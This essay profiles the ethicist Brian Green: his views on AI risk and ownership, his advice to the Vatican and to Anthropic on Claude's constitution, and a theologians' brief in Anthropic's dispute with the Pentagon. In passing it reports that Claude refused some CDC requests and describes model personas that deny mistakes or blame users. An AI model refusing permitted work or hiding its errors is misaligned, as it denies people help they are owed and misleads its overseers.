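Scherz and Green want governments and companies to restrict manipulative nudges, and suggest rules against features such as autoplay for videos. They want more experiments with keeping phones out of schools and young children off social media. They argue that people should be able to find out when an AI system is being used to judge them and to appeal the result. In medicine and criminal justice, where mistakes can ruin lives, they think human judgment should come first.

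They offer designers six questions to help separate persuasion from manipulation. Suppose a company has learned that Steve is most likely to accept an invitation to an addictive game on Wednesday afternoons. Its designers would ask whether Steve knows that someone is trying to persuade him, whether the invitation gives him a chance to deliberate, and whether the game would do him any good. They would also ask whether the invitation depends on catching him at a particular time or in a particular mood, and whether its demands on his attention leave him able to think about anything else. The invitation fails because it depends on timing, whatever the other answers are. A sunscreen advertisement shown to someone planning a desert hike probably passes, because it helps the hiker discover a need he already has.

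They also borrow from Ben Shneiderman, an expert on how people use computers, who thinks that machines should look and act like machines. His model is a device that lets hospital patients give themselves pain relief. The patient decides when to take a dose, while automatic limits prevent an overdose. Automation and human control can therefore increase together.

The boldest proposals concern ownership. The authors apply the Catholic social principle of subsidiarity to the AI economy. Under this principle, larger bodies should help smaller ones but not take over what those can do for themselves. The authors prefer spreading ownership of productive property to a universal basic income, which might leave people dependent on whoever pays it. In one hypothetical example, every citizen would hold shares in AI companies and receive dividends, but be forbidden to sell the shares. They cite Mondragón,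 a Spanish group of 81 cooperatives with 70,000 employees, as proof that a large business can work differently. They endorse no specific policy and admit that some of their ideas may contradict one another.

Dividends would protect people's incomes better than their agency. A citizen with a few shares in an AI company would have no more say over the system that denied him parole. Open AI models, which the authors also favor, give skilled people control, but they also give it to malicious people. Green has worried about malicious and reckless uses of technology for years.

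### Catastrophic risk and a slowdown

In 2018 Green told Cosgrave that technology was making the world more volatile, with bigger opportunities and bigger risks. He said small societies that once lived separately were becoming "one big planet together". He favored human space travel partly for this reason. He thought that if people are spoiling the Earth, a few of them should be safe somewhere else, while a colleague thought that people who were spoiling one planet should not spoil another.

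He did not think this would be easy. Human bodies are badly suited to space, he said, and the few days astronauts spent going to the moon seemed to have left some with lasting health problems from radiation. He was excited about Elon Musk's SpaceX but thought that it and others made the task look simpler than it is. A settlement would also do nothing for the billions of people left on Earth. It could only be insurance for the species, and only if it could survive without supplies from Earth.

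After a Vatican conference in September 2019, Green told AI and Faith that existential risk was his greatest medium-term worry. He was less concerned about AI alone than about what it adds to older dangers. He said that if governments connect AI to nuclear weapons, they take the choice to end civilization out of human hands. AI could also help people redesign living things, including themselves, and get better at killing them. The Markkula Center lists ways to mitigate and adapt to risky emerging technologies among his research interests. He didn't give a probability or date for a catastrophe in either interview, so it is hard to tell how much present benefit he would give up to avoid one.

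His longer-term worry in 2019 was that humanity would survive with enormous power and no shared idea of what to do with it. The 2025 book combines the two concerns. In it, Scherz and Green write that people who hand over more and more decisions to AI risk becoming like the infants of neglectful parents, since neither AI nor its developers can love them. They also argue that people must make very capable systems operate at human speed, at some level, to keep them under control.

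By September 2026, some of the industry's leaders were also calling for a slower pace. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the development of automated AI. *Experts* (Christian, 2026), a report for the Catholic news service OSV News, quotes Green's response that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so their judgment "should be very respected".

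This is a reasonable inference about capabilities. Whether to slow down also depends on how to weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers, and employees of AI companies have no special authority on that question. They have interests at stake too, since a slowdown could protect today's leading companies from newer rivals. But many of them would lose money if their own companies slowed down, which makes their alarm more credible. The proposal also fits the principle of subsidiarity better than it may seem to. No single company can safely slow down while its competitors continue, and no single country can easily do so either, so a larger body has to help.

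## How has he advised the Vatican and Anthropic?

Green spent the last week of September 2019 in Rome, attending a Vatican conference called "The Common Good in the Digital Age" and a meeting before it. Pope Francis addressed the participants. Green told AI and Faith afterwards that the Vatican was "very serious about AI", and guessed that Francis took a personal interest because AI could transform schools and hospitals, which the Church has long run.

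Green also said that religious communities could help technologists by noticing harms that developers overlook, such as an addictive online game that earns money while ruining its players' relationships. He said they could also introduce developers to vulnerable people whom a new tool might help.

### Tighe's search and the AI Research Group

Francis began raising AI with senior officials around 2018. *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?* (Straus, 2026) reports that he asked Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop in the Vatican's culture office, to find out who was building AI, who was studying it and where serious ethical work was going on. Tighe visited several American Catholic institutions, including Notre Dame and Santa Clara. In Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026), Green said he had heard that Francis told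 someone to "get the American Jesuit universities doing something about this". Green's account is secondhand, but it is consistent with Tighe's visits.

The AI Research Group formed in 2020 as a result of those visits. Its theologians, philosophers and ethicists study AI together and have so far published their conclusions mainly in the two books that Green worked on. Membership doesn't give anyone authority to teach for the Church, so the books are scholarship, and Catholics can disagree with their conclusions without disagreeing with the Church. Popes, by contrast, teach in encyclicals, and Vatican departments can issue formal documents, such as *Antiqua et Nova*, the 2025 text on AI and human intelligence that Tighe co-wrote.

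Green has also taken part in the Minerva Dialogues, private meetings in Rome between church officials and technology leaders. They began around 2016, and participants have included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn. The name refers to the Roman church that hosted Galileo's trial, according to National Catholic Reporter's *Why AI company Anthropic helping launch Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*. Because the meetings are private, it is hard to tell what Green contributed.

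### Commenting on Claude's constitution

Green's work with Anthropic began through a friend, Charles Camosy, a moral theologian who had interviewed him for *Crux*. In October 2025 a colleague emailed Camosy to introduce Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. Olah is an atheist, but he was looking for Catholics to talk to about ethics. Camosy contacted Green, who visited the company in December with Father Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest and co-founder of ITEC. Green described the visit to Religion News Service as exploratory. He and McGuire returned for a one-day meeting in January.

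That month Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, setting out the values and conduct it wants the model to have. The company uses the document in training and says in *Claude's new constitution* that its content directly shapes Claude's behavior. Anthropic listed Green, McGuire and Tighe among the "external commenters". National Catholic Reporter credits the three with contributing to the drafting, which suggests a larger role than "commenters" does. Outsiders can't trace any sentence of the constitution to Green without seeing his comments.

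Green calls the constitution's approach "very much a virtue ethics perspective". As he understands it, Anthropic concluded that it could not write a rule for every situation, so it tries to train Claude to see itself as a good decision-maker and act like one. If a widower asked Claude to write him a message every evening in his late wife's voice, a rule against impersonation might lead Claude to refuse him coldly, while a rule in favor of helping users might lead it to keep writing the messages for years. Anthropic hopes that a model with good character would consider what the man needs.

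This is hard to call virtue if, as Green and Scherz argue, AI systems have no responsible agency. On that account, Claude can at most imitate a virtuous person. Green could accept this, since he wants the model to behave well and doesn't need it to deserve praise. But a virtuous person copes with unfamiliar cases because she understands what is good. Theologians can't determine whether an imitation will also cope, because that takes experiments.

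### The March meeting

In late March 2026 Anthropic brought about 15 Christian leaders to its San Francisco headquarters for two days. Most accounts give March, but Religion News Service dates a gathering of about the same size to April. The leaders were Catholics and Protestants from churches, universities and business, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*. The group discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk, and someone asked whether a chatbot could be a "child of God". Green said AI sentience was not central. According to Business Report (2026), the visitors spent most of their time with the interpretability staff.

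Much of the discussion Green has described concerned "personas", the characters a model can take on. Some are bad, and may deny a mistake or blame the user for it. One proposal from the religious leaders was to offer Claude something like the Catholic sacrament of confession, in which a person admits a wrong and receives forgiveness. Green explained the reasoning to Religion News Service: "The internet is very lacking in forgiveness." A model trained on internet text may never learn that forgiveness is possible.

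People who admit a mistake online often get mocked for it, so a model that learns from their arguments may learn to deny and deflect. Developers could apply the idea by adding training examples in which someone admits an error, repairs the damage and carries on, and then measuring whether the model conceals fewer of its own errors. The comparison with the sacrament is looser, because a Catholic in confession has to be sorry and intend to do better, and Green doesn't think a machine has the inner life that sorrow requires. A model may also learn that an apology settles everything, when the user still needs the mistake fixed.

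No published account of these meetings identifies a change that Anthropic made to Claude or its constitution because of Green's advice, or reports that the company paid him. Green told Scientific American, in *The pope is warning about AI*, that everyone at his meeting was keen to listen, but there was also "a question of what do we do with this information". He expects Anthropic to try religious ideas and keep whatever improves the model's behavior. Some sessions were awkward. beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude's Spiritual Development* reports that, according to one participant, senior staff became visibly emotional about how AI development had gone up to then.

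In late April, Anthropic went on to meet people from other traditions, including Jews, Hindus, Sikhs and Mormons. Green had also supported the company in court by then.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From the start, Anthropic's terms for military customers forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. In fall 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

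On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. That label keeps a supplier out of defense work. Officials usually reserve it for foreign adversaries, according to Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026).

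The government has a serious case. Elected leaders and their commanders, unlike a software company, answer to the public for military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Commanders who have built a model into their planning also need to know that it will work when they use it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the government's lawyers cited the refusals repeatedly. They also argued that Anthropic's hostility in the press made it impossible to trust the company with the integrity of its models.

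Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. That gap in the law helps explain why Anthropic would not accept "lawful" as the standard. Crux quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, who observed that the government can already buy location data and other records without this legally counting as surveillance. It has lacked the staff to go through them all, and AI removes that limit.

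### What the theologians argued

Fourteen Catholic scholars filed a friend-of-the-court brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case, in the federal district court for Northern California on 13 March. Three days later the signers, who called themselves Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), filed it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., where Anthropic had brought a second case. Camosy led the effort and wrote the substance of the argument with Green, the philosopher Joseph Vukov and the moral theologian Brian J.A. Boyd. Vukov, of Loyola University Chicago, also belongs to the AI Research Group.

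Their argument about weapons is based on the Catholic conditions for fighting justly. Whoever uses force must judge that it is proportionate to a legitimate military goal, and must not target noncombatants. The four authors hold that these judgments require practical wisdom and that only a human being can make them. A drone that spots an armed enemy beside a school bus may estimate the children's chances of survival very accurately, but no person has decided whether killing the man is worth the danger to them. The authors conclude that autonomous weapons fail the conditions "by definition", and would reject even a perfectly reliable one. They add that such weapons make it unclear who is responsible and speed up decisions until people can no longer take part, a worry Green and Scherz also raise in their book.

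A critic could answer that the human judgment may come before the weapon fires. A captain who switches on a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles has already decided what it may fire at. The brief objects to weapons without "meaningful human oversight", so it might well permit this one. But it doesn't define "meaningful", and much of the public argument about autonomous weapons is over that word.

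On surveillance, the authors argue that privacy protects the relationships in which people confide in one another. A government that searches everyone's private messages for its own purposes treats those relationships as a source of data. The authors grant that privacy is not an absolute right. They also appeal to subsidiarity, because mass surveillance moves power from local communities to a distant authority that doesn't know how people there live. The subsidiarity argument works well against watching a whole population, but it is less useful for questions of national defense, which no town can provide for itself.

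The brief's signers go further than Anthropic, which objects to autonomous weapons only because the technology is not yet good enough. Green told Crux that "at some point our two organizations may no longer agree", referring to the Church and Anthropic, but that they should work together for now. His phrasing makes him sound like a spokesman for the Church, but the signers state in the brief that they speak only for themselves.

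### Where the cases stand

The two courts have reached opposite results, partly because Hegseth acted under two different laws. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She noted that Anthropic cannot access Claude once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

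The appeals court in Washington reviewed Hegseth's designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. In an order on 8 April, it accepted the theologians' brief and declined to suspend the designation. On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

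Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were morally right. The brief is most relevant to the question of trust. If a large and very old church also rejects these uses of AI, a company's refusal to allow them is weak evidence that it is hostile to its own country. This doesn't resolve the concern two of the appeals judges raised at the hearing in May, that a model might behave unpredictably.

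### Green on *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV released his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May, and Olah was among the guests at its presentation. Green found the invitation "a little surprising" but not unexpected, because the Vatican had been talking with technology companies for a decade. He told National Catholic Reporter that Olah was "probably the right person" out of everyone in the industry. Green praised Anthropic for standing by its two limits at a cost to its business, but added that the company was by no means perfect. Anthropic has not signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 Vatican statement that Microsoft and IBM have signed.

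Green gave his fullest comments on the encyclical in a Council on Foreign Relations webinar, *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*. He said it was so broad that almost everyone would find something to like and most people in business would find something they would rather not hear. Asked what lawmakers should do, he said many people want policies from the pope, but the Church prefers to supply principles and let experts apply them. He then named some of his own priorities, starting with protecting children from manipulation by AI and keeping schools working. He also wanted governments to act early on the danger AI poses to the control of nuclear weapons.

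He was guarded about whether companies would listen. He said some encourage employees to raise ethical problems, while others actively suppress such thinking. Respecting human dignity may cost money, he added, and "a lot of the times, it just comes down to the bottom line".

### Moral credit and political allies

Critics have suggested that Anthropic might be "pope-washing", or using the Church's good name to distract from its conduct. Some of the Christians at the March meeting initially wondered whether the company wanted political allies, Green told *The Washington Post*, in remarks that appear in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*. Anthropic was then fighting the government in court and had given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI regulation. Green said he found the staff very sincere, and added, "Do they have blind spots? Yes.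 That's exactly why they want us there."

The dates partly support him. Olah was looking for Catholics in October 2025, months before the break with the Pentagon, so that fight is unlikely to have been his reason. Still, two of the people Anthropic had consulted helped write a brief supporting the company. The signers state that nobody else wrote or paid for the brief, and Anthropic had already published Green's name as a commenter on the constitution. But the brief's biography of Green leaves out his work with the company, which a judge would have wanted to know about when deciding how much weight to give his opinion.

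Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that outsiders should try to judge executives' sincerity. She told Scientific American that it may make more sense to look at their actions and business incentives. Green argues that religious thinkers would quickly notice insincerity and that the backlash would hurt the company. They might notice it in meetings, but they can't see what happens to their advice during training, and sincere staff can lose an argument with colleagues who have a product to release. Wagman (2026) reports in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone* that Olah said at the Vatican that AI companies work under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Green has seen this happen. He recalled that around 2018 he and his colleagues worked on ethics materials with Google and with companies he still can't name, and that some of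 those companies later had "trouble with ethics".

By Véliz's standard, Anthropic's best evidence is that it risked a contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to drop the two limits. The theologians can't take credit for that refusal, because the limits were in Anthropic's military terms before Olah went looking for theologians. The meetings are much weaker evidence, but Anthropic could strengthen it by publishing what its religious advisers recommended and which suggestions it tried.

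Véliz also worries that religious language about AI creates loyalties that are hard to change through reasoning and helps leaders inspire obedience. A company that asks clergy whether its product might be a child of God invites that concern. Green is a fairly good person to include in that discussion, because he has said plainly that AI cannot love anyone on our behalf.
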